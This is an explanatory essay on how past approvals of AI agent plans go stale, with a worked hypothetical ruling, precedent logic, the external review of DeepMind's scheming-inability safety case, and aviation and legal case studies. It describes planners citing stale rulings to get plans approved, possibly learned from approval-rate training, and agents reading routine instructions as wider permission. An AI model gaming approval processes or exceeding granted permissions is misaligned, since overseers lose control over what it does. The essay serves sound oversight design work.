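# How past approvals of AI plans go out of date, and how to retire them

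## How an approval of an AI plan becomes a precedent

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, and sending requests to other systems. Before an agent takes an important action, a person or a second program often checks its plan. A ruling is the written outcome of that check, along with the reasons for it. When a later plan looks much like one already approved, reviewers tend to approve it because of the earlier ruling. That ruling has then become a precedent in roughly the legal sense, a past decision that settles a later one.

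A ruling on an AI plan rests on facts about a particular model, its tools and its surroundings, all of which can change within months. A ruling is stale when the facts that made it right no longer hold, even though its text is unchanged. Precedent decay is the process by which rulings in a ruling library (the stored collection that reviewers consult) become stale. An organisation can respond by checking old rulings on a schedule, giving them expiry dates, tying them to a measured level of capability, or openly overruling them. Judging these remedies requires knowing how a ruling is made and what gives it force over later plans.

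### Separate roles for planning, judging and acting

Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described the open agency model, an arrangement that routinely produces rulings on plans. People prompt generative models with goals, and the models return a range of plans. Other models critique the plans and help select among them. Task agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors follow the results and guide revisions. Drexler contrasts this model with the older picture of a single agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and then acts.

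Plans in this arrangement are written documents. The components that will act on a plan must be able to interpret it, and Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Reviewers can file a written plan, compare it with another and cite it later. They can't do this with a plan that exists only inside a neural network.

Drexler also stresses that the model describes roles and leaves open which systems fill them. Large and very capable models could fill any or all of them. A company can therefore put a stronger model into the acting role without changing anything else, including the ruling library. Drexler mentions precedents only in a footnote, as something a prompt to a planning model might include to suggest the general shape of a plan. Old rulings could also influence proposals this way, since a planner given examples of approved plans is likely to produce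 similar ones.

### Why reviewers reuse old rulings

Reviewing agents' requests takes a lot of attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents working on files, lists the user's review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises anything the script contains.

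In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about approval decisions. Respondents weighed an action's scope and risk, its fit with the task, their familiarity with the agent and the environment in which it ran. Their scrutiny also varied with time pressure. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. A permission system that learns from a user's past clicks can therefore create precedents from approvals the user gave without thinking.

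Commercial products offer few alternatives to asking the user for each approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that the only alternative is often an automatic reviewer, itself a language model, over which the user may have little or no control. Some systems ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Others let the user choose "always allow", which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as relieving fatigue but silently widening what the system trusts. An "always allow" click sets a crude precedent because it records the user's decision without the reasons for it.

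One experiment bears on whether standing approvals do worse than fresh ones. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants set one rule for each category of consequence before supervising a simulated day of agent actions. According to the summary by Salerno and colleagues, which gives a sample of 113 participants, these standing rules blocked less overreach than either case-by-case human approval or automated review. But a human explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time, so fresh approval doesn't reliably prevent overreach either. The result applies only loosely to precedents, because participants wrote their rules before any action, whereas a precedent starts with a ruling on an actual plan.

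A ruling library is the more careful way to save effort. It follows an AI method called case-based reasoning. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) lists the method's four usual steps: retrieving similar past cases, reusing their solutions, revising them to fit, and retaining the new experience. For approvals, the last step means that a plan approved based on an old ruling enters the library as a new ruling.

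Researchers now propose the same method for aligning AI models with human values. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes a University of Washington project to build a repository of cases that would guide a model much as precedents guide a lawyer. The researchers collect cases, ask experts which facts would change their judgement, and use a language model to vary those facts. When Caputo wrote, nobody had yet used the repository to train a model.

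### What a ruling record holds

A hypothetical company keeps a ruling library. Its Ruling 12 lets an agent change settings on the company's test servers, where engineers try things out before customers depend on them. The agent works overnight with nobody watching. A full record of the ruling has six fields.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for Ruling 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What the agent proposes to do | Change settings on the test servers overnight |
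| Factors | Recorded facts that count for or against approval | For: the plan touches only test servers; the agent logs its changes; the team can undo everything by morning. Against: nobody is watching |
| Outcome | Approval or refusal | Approval |
| Reasons | The factors on which the reviewers relied | All three factors in favour |
| Configuration | The model with its tools, permissions, instructions, data and surroundings | The model's name and version, its permissions on the test servers, its instructions |
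| Date | When the reviewers decided | Month 0 |

Formal models of legal precedent include less information. In *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026), a case consists of its factors, the court's reason and the outcome. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) adds the time of the decision and the court that made it, since both help determine which of two conflicting precedents prevails. Neither model separately records the configuration. A lawsuit usually concerns something that has already happened, whereas approval of a plan is a forecast of what a system will do, and that forecast depends on the system.

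Ruling 12 also depended on two premises that the reviewers had in mind but did not write down. The agent of the time lost track of a task after about an hour, so "overnight" in practice meant an hour's work and little after that. And the test servers had no route to the live system that serves customers. The first is an inability premise, meaning that the plan was safe partly because the agent was not capable enough to do serious harm with it. The second was a fact about the agent's surroundings. Practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues weighed matters of both kinds, considering their familiarity with the agent and the environment it runs in.

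Ten months later, a stronger agent proposes to reorganise the test servers and cites Ruling 12. The job will take all night, and this agent can keep working that long. During those ten months, engineers have set up the test servers to share login keys with the live system.

### The rule that carries an approval over to a new plan

"Similar enough" is too vague to settle what Ruling 12 requires of the reviewer who receives this second plan, but legal theory has a more exact test. Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, belongs to a line of work that treats precedent as a kind of logic. The simplest theory in that line is the result model, in which an old case controls a new one only if the new one is at least as strong for the side that won the old one. It does not take into account what the earlier court said about its reasons. Horty (2025), in the book *The Logic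 of Precedent*, prefers the name "a fortiori model", from the Latin for "with stronger reason".

For AI plans the a fortiori rule runs as follows. Reviewers must approve a new plan if it has every favourable factor of a plan they have already approved, and no unfavourable factor that the approved plan lacked. In set notation, let P be the approved plan and Q the new one. Write P⁺ for the recorded factors in favour of P and P⁻ for those against it, and likewise for Q. Then reviewers must approve Q whenever

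P⁺ ⊆ Q⁺ and Q⁻ ⊆ P⁻.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) express the same constraint as a two-way monotonicity, meaning that an approved plan stays approved if one adds factors in its favour or removes factors against it.

If either condition fails, the rule no longer dictates the answer, and the plan may still be approved. Mullins illustrates this with an airline that lawfully kept a passenger's pet crocodile off a flight as a safety risk, although the animal was on a leash or in a cage. A later passenger brings a dog that is also restrained and also poses a risk, but it is an assistance animal, which is a new factor in the passenger's favor. The crocodile case therefore does not bind the court, which may decide either way.

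The rule requires approval of the reorganisation. For Ruling 12, P⁺ contains "only test servers", "changes logged" and "reversible by morning", and P⁻ contains "nobody watching". The new plan, as written, has exactly the same four factors, so both conditions hold, and a reviewer who objects can cite nothing on the record. The longer attention span and the shared keys are in neither set, and the rule compares only factors, so neither they nor the changed model version in the configuration field affects the result.

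Omitting an unfavourable factor from the new plan's record is more dangerous than omitting a favourable one. If a favourable factor is missing, the first condition fails and the plan goes to a fresh review, which takes time but is safe. If an unfavourable factor is missing, such as the shared keys, the second condition still holds and the plan goes through. Logicians call treating a factor as absent because the record doesn't mention it the closed-world assumption, and Mullins reports good arguments for deciding factor by factor whether to make it. For example, if a form had no box for keys, a missing entry is no reason to assume that the server shares none.

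Horty prefers the reason model, which gives weight to the reasons that the earlier court stated. If the reviewers had based Ruling 12 on reversibility alone, the ruling would also govern a plan with no logging, unless that plan had some new factor against it. Liu and colleagues note that the result model is the special case in which the stated reason includes every favourable factor, and the two models agree on Ruling 12 as recorded. The reason model requires every approval that the result model requires. The reorganisation is therefore approved even on the narrowest reading of the precedent.

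Lawyers can also avoid an awkward precedent by rereading it as having depended on a fact of the old case that the court did not mention in its reasons. Mullins gives the example of an English doctrine that spared employers from liability when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided it by confining the earlier cases to employees engaged in the same activity. In Mullins's formal version, though, the extra fact must already be among the recorded facts of the old case. The one-hour limit is not in the record of Ruling 12, so the reviewer cannot use this method either. Formal models also allow overruling, in which a body with the authority to do so ends a precedent's binding force.

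### Wrong, stale and misapplied rulings

An approval that cites an earlier decision may turn out badly because that decision was wrong, because circumstances have changed since, or because the decision was cited wrongly.

A ruling is wrong from the start if the facts at the time did not support it. Ruling 12 would have been wrong from the start if the test servers had shared keys with the live system when the company made it and no reviewer had checked, even if nothing went wrong for ten months. A stale ruling was right when made, but a premise it depended on is no longer true. A misapplied ruling may still be sound for the plan it was about, but someone has cited it for a plan it never covered. Suppose an engineer relied on Ruling 12 to have the agent delete the company's only backups overnight. Nobody could undo the deletion by morning, so the new plan would lack one of the original plan's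 favourable factors, and the a fortiori rule would not support it.

Competent reviewers can tell these apart by asking whether they would approve the original plan, unchanged, with today's model and network. If they would, the ruling is sound but was misapplied. If they would refuse it, they then need to decide whether it should also have been refused on the facts at the time. If so, the ruling was wrong; otherwise it has become stale. A thin record makes the original facts hard to judge. For example, the file on Ruling 12 doesn't show whether its reviewers checked that the servers were isolated or just assumed it.

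On the facts as given, Ruling 12 is stale. The original plan was safe for an agent that could work for only an hour on isolated machines, but today's reviewers should refuse even that plan for an agent that can work all night and reach the live system's keys. The size of the change was never a recorded factor, so the a fortiori rule doesn't consider it, although the plan's wording can fairly be read to cover only a change of settings and not something as large as a reorganisation. If the company therefore treats the episode as a misapplication, it will cancel the reorganisation but keep Ruling 12 in the library, and the next small change of settings will be approved while the servers still share their keys.

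## Why a sound approval becomes unsafe when it is reused

Ruling 12 went out of date because the agent became more capable and its surroundings changed. A ruling can also go out of date because agents carry out the approved act far more often, reviewers can no longer follow the plans that cite it, or many small extensions have made it cover plans very different from the one its reviewers saw.

### Ability that nobody recorded

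Suppose engineers had never shared the keys and only the agent had changed. Each month the company upgrades the model, and the agent resubmits the original plan word for word. Let Qₜ be the plan resubmitted in month t. Its recorded factors are always those of Ruling 12, so Qₜ⁺ = P⁺ and Qₜ⁻ = P⁻. The a fortiori rule therefore requires approval every month, however able the agent has become, because ability was never a recorded factor.

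The reviewers in month 0 had no particular reason to list what the agent couldn't do. If an agent loses track of what it's doing after an hour, few people would think to write on a form that it can't search for passwords overnight.

A later reviewer can still repair the omission by adding an unfavourable factor, "can work unattended for more than an hour", to the form for new plans. Qₜ⁻ then contains a factor that P⁻ lacks, so the second condition fails and the plan goes to a fresh review. Nobody has to amend Ruling 12, because reviewers can treat a factor missing from the old record as absent, which is the cautious reading here. But someone has to think of the right ability and test for it before it matters.

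### Competence as a reason for approval

Recording an agent's ability does not help if reviewers count it in favour of approval when it should count against it. Suppose the reviewers of Ruling 12 had worried about a clumsy agent breaking things, and so had listed "competent at server administration" as a fourth favourable factor. The agent of month 10 is even more competent, so it has this factor, both conditions hold, and the approval stands. If the form graded competence from 1 to 10 and the reviewers had approved the plan at level 4, the rule would require approval at every level from 5 to 10. This is the monotonicity that Liu and colleagues described, applied to a factor that comes in degrees.

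Real risk need not fall steadily as competence rises. These invented figures give the chance of serious damage in one night:

| Competence | From a mistake | From the agent finding a way into the live system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |

A company that accepts a risk of up to 2% should approve the plan at competence levels 4 and 6 and refuse it at level 9. A rule that treats competence only as an advantage can't give that answer, because it can't set an upper limit. Splitting competence into two factors solves the logical problem. "Makes few mistakes" counts in favour of approval and "can find ways round access limits" counts against it, so the stronger agent's plan has an unfavourable factor that the old plan lacked. Separating the two is harder in practice, because the same planning skill may well raise both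 scores.

### An inability argument under outside review

The safety case that Google DeepMind published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025 has this difficulty. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, DeepMind argued that the model could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the argument, each working about one day a week for three months.

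DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and how people are overseeing it. Tests on stand-in tasks then indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. This inability premise is easier to check than the premise behind Ruling 12 because DeepMind wrote it down.

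The reviewers' main worry about how long the safety case would stay valid was that customers want the abilities it assumes the AI lacks. Situational awareness lets an agent do useful work independently. Stealth draws on creativity and planning. Deception requires a model of what other people believe, which is valuable even in an ordinary chatbot. Until the next assessment, the developer is therefore working to build abilities that would undermine the safety case. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask how long a safety case stays valid and what justifies that period. They also want the case to specify which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

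DeepMind limited its case to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers considered this limit informal because it gave no measurable criteria for when the argument would fail. They also found that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in deployment, though they moderately supported the narrower claim about the tasks tested.

An inability premise can also be about the wrong ability. The reviewers' counterexample is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage required no stealth, only access to a privileged channel and a failure of ordinary controls. A developer could therefore measure stealth carefully at every release and still miss a model that could do severe harm without it.

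The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its weak points. Their criticism matters most for anyone who later cites the argument for a newer model as if the question were settled.

### The same approval in new surroundings

An approval can become unsafe when a system is used in a new setting, even if the system itself hasn't changed. Barrett and colleagues could not determine whether "internal deployment" of Gemini meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. The same model would pose very different risks in those two deployments.

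For example, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to guidance software that was practically the same as Ariane 4's.

One part of this software aligned the guidance unit before launch. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might grow too large for such a conversion. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4's flight path, the number stayed within its limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, and the conversion failed.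 The backup guidance unit shut down, and the active unit, running identical software, followed a fraction of a second later. The main computer treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The alignment function had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On earlier Ariane models it kept running so that a countdown could restart quickly after a late hold, which the operators had needed once, in 1989. The project kept the function for commonality with those models. The board presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

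For similar reasons, the project and its reviewers missed several chances to catch the problem. The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In 1992 the project also decided to leave the real units out of its full flight simulations, partly because it considered them already qualified. The source code included no explanation for leaving three variables unprotected, and the board found that the amount of documentation had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software and giving the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code.

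Strictly, the Ariane 4 approval was misapplied, not stale, because the design was still safe on Ariane 4. The distinction is less clear in AI deployments. Everybody knew that Ariane 5 was a new rocket, which gave engineers a chance to ask whether old justifications still held. When the hypothetical company's engineers set up shared keys, the test servers kept their name and "touches only test servers" remained true on every form, so nothing prompted anyone to look at Ruling 12 again.

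### An approved act repeated many times

Ruling 12 covers one night's work and puts no limit on the number of nights. If each run has probability p of causing serious damage, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such event in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the risk on a single night is very small. Over a year of nightly runs, the chance of at least one bad outcome is 3.6%. If the company then applies the ruling to 40 groups of servers, there are 14,600 runs a year and the chance rises to 77%. The factors are identical in every run, and a reviewer who considers the runs one at a time would never see the total risk.

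Software failures are often not independent. Copies of an agent share a model and its flaws, so they may all fail on the same night, much as Ariane 5's two guidance units failed almost together. Speed makes this worse. Barrett and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, where one faulty software release in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

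Repetition can also build up a harm that no single act would cause. The best evidence comes from the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, KNKT, examined Boeing's safety analysis. Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation as "Major", less severe than "Hazardous" or "Catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds and could counter each activation by pulling on the control column. Because of that rating, Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous failure analyses and could rely on one sensor instead of two.

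Boeing then made MCAS stronger. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft, published in 2020, the original design could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at higher speeds. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much, and let MCAS act at lower speeds. KNKT found that the simulator tests behind the hazard rating had never included the full 2.5-degree movement or repeated activations. If the pilots did not correct enough after each activation, the movements could add up until the control column could no longer hold the nose up. On the Lion Air flight, false sensor data set off MCAS more than 20 times. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people.

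The early assessment was not fully sound even for the weaker design. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. This made the three-second assumption doubtful from the start. The increase in power undermined a different assumption, about how far the stabiliser could move.

### Plans that reviewers can no longer follow

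MCAS also shows how reviewers can lose track of what they have approved. Boeing managers approved the stronger design on the morning of 30 March 2016. A little over three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Transportation Committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

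Boeing told the committee that it had informed regulators of the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. This is compatible with what the US Transportation Department's inspector general found. Flight-test staff at the FAA knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not, and Boeing had submitted no documents detailing it (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020). An international panel of aviation authorities similarly found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments. Low staffing probably made this worse, since the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers for about 1,500 Boeing employees authorized to act on the regulator's behalf.

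Reviewers of AI plans face a larger version of this mismatch. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems can act faster than human employees and produce more output than people can realistically check, while the people checking tend to trust automated results, tire of alerts and work under time pressure. A model's output may also manipulate them.

In Ruling 12, the affected factor is "the agent logs its changes". An agent that works for an hour might make 40 changes, which an engineer can read in 40 minutes at one minute each. An agent that works all night might make 3,000, which would take 50 hours. The agent still logs everything, so the factor remains in both P⁺ and Q⁺. But reviewers valued the log because somebody could read it before the working day began, which is no longer possible. The same may be true of "reversible by morning", if later changes depend on earlier ones and nobody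 can work out which to undo first.

### Small extensions that add up

Under the a fortiori rule alone, a chain of approvals cannot weaken the recorded case for a plan. If P requires approval of Q, and Q requires approval of R, then

P⁺ ⊆ Q⁺ ⊆ R⁺ and R⁻ ⊆ Q⁻ ⊆ P⁻,

so P requires approval of R directly. However long the chain, the last plan is at least as strong on the recorded factors as the first.

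However, facts that the record leaves out can change unchecked. Suppose each new plan touches 20% more servers than the one it cites, and the form has no box for the number of servers. The tenth new plan then touches about six times as many servers as the original (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), although no reviewer has approved an increase of more than 20%.

The recorded factors can also drift through fresh reviews. Suppose a plan matches Ruling 12 but also restarts the servers. This new unfavourable factor triggers a fresh review, and the reviewers approve the plan, seeing only one difference from a familiar case. The next plan restarts the servers and also changes user accounts, again one difference from the latest approval. After five such steps, the latest ruling has five more unfavourable factors than Ruling 12. Reviewers were free to refuse at each step, but from then on the rule obliges them to approve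 any plan with the same favourable factors and any combination of those unfavourable ones. Chains of medical device approvals can grow in much the same way.

MCAS changed considerably but kept the same name. An earlier version on a US Air Force tanker could move the stabiliser only once per activation, had limited power, used at least two sensors, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick. The first design for the 737 MAX could act repeatedly and relied on one sensor. The 2016 redesign then let it move the stabiliser further and operate at lower speeds. Someone who knew only that Boeing had used MCAS before would have known very little about the version that entered service.

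Agents may stretch an approval themselves. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had read routine instructions as wider permission.

### Courts that declined to extend a precedent

American judges have twice in recent years faced an old rule that appeared to cover a new technology. Their response shows what reviewers need to stop a precedent from spreading. In *United States v. Robinson* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that police need no warrant to search a person they have lawfully arrested. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court had to decide whether this rule extended to the data on an arrested person's phone. A mechanical reading of the rule would cover the data, since a phone is one more object that officers find on the person.

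The Court instead went back to the reasons for the rule. According to extracts from the opinion published by Indiana Courts (2014), *Robinson* rested on the danger that a suspect might harm officers or destroy evidence, and on the view that arrest itself greatly reduces a person's privacy. The Court found no comparable dangers in digital data and noted that phones hold vast amounts of personal information. In a passage quoted in EPIC's *Riley v. California*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that equating a search of a phone's data with a search of physical items was like equating a horseback ride with a flight to the moon. The Court therefore declined to extend *Robinson* to phone data and held that police must generally get a warrant to search it.

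The old rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) was the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Police had obtained records of which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that access to days or months of such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). The doctrine depended on people choosing to share the information, but the Court thought that nobody shares location data voluntarily in a meaningful sense, because phones have become such a pervasive part of daily life (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026).

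The most recent ruling in this line is *Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Virginia had obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones near the scene. The appeals court had held that this was not a search, reasoning that people generally let technology companies collect their data voluntarily (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*). The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three and sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the warrant had been good enough. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the decision would not change the outcome for Chatrie.

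*Chatrie* also extended a precedent. *Carpenter* had concerned days or months of records, while *Chatrie* involved a few hours. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes Justice Kagan's majority opinion as treating the extension as an easy step, because Google's data shared the essential characteristics of the cell tower records. A precedent made to correct an older one can be extended in the same way, although here each extension makes the police seek permission more often, and a mistaken extension is likely to delay them.

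In *Riley* and *Carpenter*, the Court kept the older precedent for the situations it fitted rather than overruling it, which would have required separate grounds. The Court could do this because the earlier opinions gave reasons that judges could test against new facts, and because judges may treat a fact as important even if no earlier court had listed it. A reviewer with the file on Ruling 12 has the earlier reasons, but may not be free to weigh a new fact if the approval form offers a fixed list of factors and no place to write "the agent can reach the live system's keys". Even with that freedom, correction can be slow, as in *Chatrie*, where seven years passed between the search and the ruling on it.

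### A planner that picks its own precedent

A large library of rulings adds another danger, because whoever proposes a plan can usually choose which ruling to cite. Suppose that five rulings fit a job, and that each has a 10% chance of being stale, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is stale is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Picking a ruling at random would produce a stale one 10% of the time, but a planner who chooses deliberately may cite a stale one up to 41% of the time. With ten suitable rulings the figure is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%, so a library becomes more dangerous as it grows even if the proportion of stale rulings stays the same.

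Citing a stale ruling does no harm if a sound one would have supported the same plan, but rulings for similar jobs usually allow slightly different things. For example, four of the company's five rulings on server work might require an engineer on call, while only Ruling 12 lets the agent work unattended. A planner trying to finish by morning will plan to work unattended overnight and cite Ruling 12.

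A planner can cite a stale ruling without knowing it is stale or intending to deceive anyone. A plan that today's reviewers would refuse can pass only on a ruling that is stale, wrong or misapplied. A planner that tries one citation after another until a plan gets through will therefore tend to find such rulings, and a planner trained on its approval rate could learn to prefer them.

People sometimes deliberately describe a new function as part of an existing one. Minutes obtained by the House Transportation Committee show that Boeing employees met in June 2013 to discuss how to describe MCAS. They were concerned that calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training, so they agreed to treat it as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on the 737. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the approach. The committee accepted that the description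 was technically accurate, and noted that Boeing did call MCAS new in some of the material it gave the FAA. But comparing MCAS to Speed Trim helped to obscure how different it was. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on features of the aircraft, none of them specifically about MCAS.

In court, the opposing lawyer can point to cases the other side left out. An approval process has no such opponent unless the company appoints one. Having the reviewer rather than the planner search the library helps only somewhat, because under the a fortiori rule one matching approval is enough to allow a plan, even when four others would not support it. So the reviewer also has to be able to ask why only one ruling allows the plan.

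The 41% figure also depends on the rulings going stale independently. If all five rest on the same inability premise, such as the agent's one-hour limit, the chance that at least one is stale is 10%. But all five then go stale together, so a reviewer who checks a stale ruling against the other four will find that they agree with it.

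## How fast approvals age, and how often to re-check them

The 10% chance of staleness in the last example was an assumption. To decide how often to re-check its old rulings, a company needs to know how quickly they go stale. There seems to be no published figure for approvals of AI plans, but legal scholars have measured how quickly courts stop citing old cases, and computer scientists have measured how quickly automated approvals expire in simulated systems.

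### Precedents as capital that loses value

Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, treated a body of precedents as capital, much like a factory's machines. New decisions add to the stock each year, while changing conditions take away a fixed share of its value. If S is the stock, I the previous year's additions and d the rate of depreciation, then

Sₜ = Iₜ₋₁ + (1 − d)Sₜ₋₁.

A precedent becomes less informative as circumstances change. A decision about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons loses some of its value once people drive cars. Landes and Posner expected narrow precedents to lose value faster than broad ones. A ruling that railroads must post flagmen at certain crossings should age faster than a general principle of liability for accidents. Most rulings on AI plans are very narrow, since each concerns one model with one set of tools, so by this reasoning they should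 age quickly.

To estimate d, the two scholars recorded the age of every case cited in samples of federal court decisions, mostly from 1974 and 1975. They then divided the citations to each past year by the number of opinions courts issued that year. Otherwise, recent years would have looked more useful simply because courts were issuing more opinions. A growing ruling library needs the same correction. Most estimates fell between 2% and 7% a year, so a precedent loses half its value in 10 to 35 years. In civil rights, which new legislation had transformed, appeals court precedents lost about 33% a year, a half-life of two years, though this figure came from a small sample.

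Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, followed cases forward in time instead. They used all 6,299 decisions that the Supreme Court issued between its 1946 and 2004 terms, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. The Court's citations to a case fell by about 81% between the case's first year and its twentieth. If the decline were exponential, with the same proportion lost every year, the half-life H would satisfy 0.19 = (1/2)^(19/H), which gives

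H = 19 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.19) ≈ 7.9 years.

The decline is faster at first and slower later than a constant half-life implies. A half-life of 7.9 years means a loss of 58% every decade, but Black and Spriggs found a loss of 65% in the first ten years and only 11% in the ten years after a case turns 40. One likely reason is that any collection of precedents mixes short-lived and durable ones, and the short-lived ones drop out early. Very little else predicted the speed of decline. The subject of a case and the politics of the judges made almost no difference, and a case's own citation history made only a modest one.

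However, a case can remain valid even as courts cite it less. They may stop citing a sound case because a newer one restates its rule, or because the disputes it covered no longer arise. Landes and Posner describe an extreme case, the "superprecedent", which settles a question so clearly that nobody litigates it again and no court needs to cite it. Conversely, in a ruling library, the agent may cite Ruling 12 every night even though that ruling is stale. Citation counts are therefore useful for showing how much depends on a ruling, but they don't show whether it is still right.

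A company can measure how fast approvals go stale by having reviewers re-judge a random sample of old ones. The reviewers, who aren't told the original outcomes, judge each plan twice, first on the facts at the time and then on today's facts. The first judgment keeps approvals that were wrong from the start out of the count. If the sample is 50 approvals from a year ago, and reviewers would have approved all 50 then but only 30 now, 40% have gone stale in a year. If approvals go stale at a constant rate λ, the share still sound after t years is e^(−λt), so λ = −ln 0.6, or about 0.5 a year.

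### How soon an automated approval expires

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) reports a test of this kind on automated approvals, over a far shorter time. It studies self-adaptive systems, in which a controller keeps adjusting something, such as a network of sensors, as conditions change. The controller proposes an adjustment, and a language model approves or rejects it. The network keeps changing while the model works, so an approval can be right for the conditions the model saw but wrong by the time the adjustment takes effect.

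They define an approval as expired if the action was admissible when checked but is inadmissible when used. The expiry rate is the share of correct approvals that expire after a delay of K control steps, where a control step is one cycle of observing and acting. The delay starts at the observation, not at the verdict. If two seconds pass between observation and action, and the controller acts every quarter of a second, then K is 8. The delay is measured in control steps rather than months, and the length of a step is different in each simulated system.

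To find the expiry rate, the researchers replayed recorded runs. They applied the same mechanical rule to each proposed action twice, leaving the action unchanged but using the conditions at the time and then those K steps later. This is like asking whether reviewers would approve an old plan, unchanged, today.

They also proposed a way to estimate how long each approval will last, which they call its validity horizon. Let m be the safety margin, meaning the distance between the current reading and the limit, and let v be the average size of recent changes per step. The horizon is then

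h = m / v.

For example, one of the simulated networks may lose at most 10% of its data packets. If it is now losing 6%, and this figure has recently moved by about one percentage point per step, the horizon is four steps. An approval that takes eight steps to arrive is too old, so the system uses a fallback action instead. The average is weighted towards recent changes:

vₜ = 0.1 × |zₜ − zₜ₋₁| + 0.9 × vₜ₋₁,

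where z is the reading. A maximum horizon and a minimum value for v prevent a reading that happens to stand still from producing an approval that lasts forever.

The researchers tested the method in five simulated environments, with a delay of eight steps:

| Environment | Approvals that expired, no horizon | Approvals that expired, with horizon |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT, a sensor network | 24.0% | 0.0% |
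| SimTune, which tunes a simulator for cloud computing | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| mRUBiS, an online marketplace that repairs itself | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| SWITCH, which changes between image-recognition models | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| SimDex, which assigns jobs to computers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

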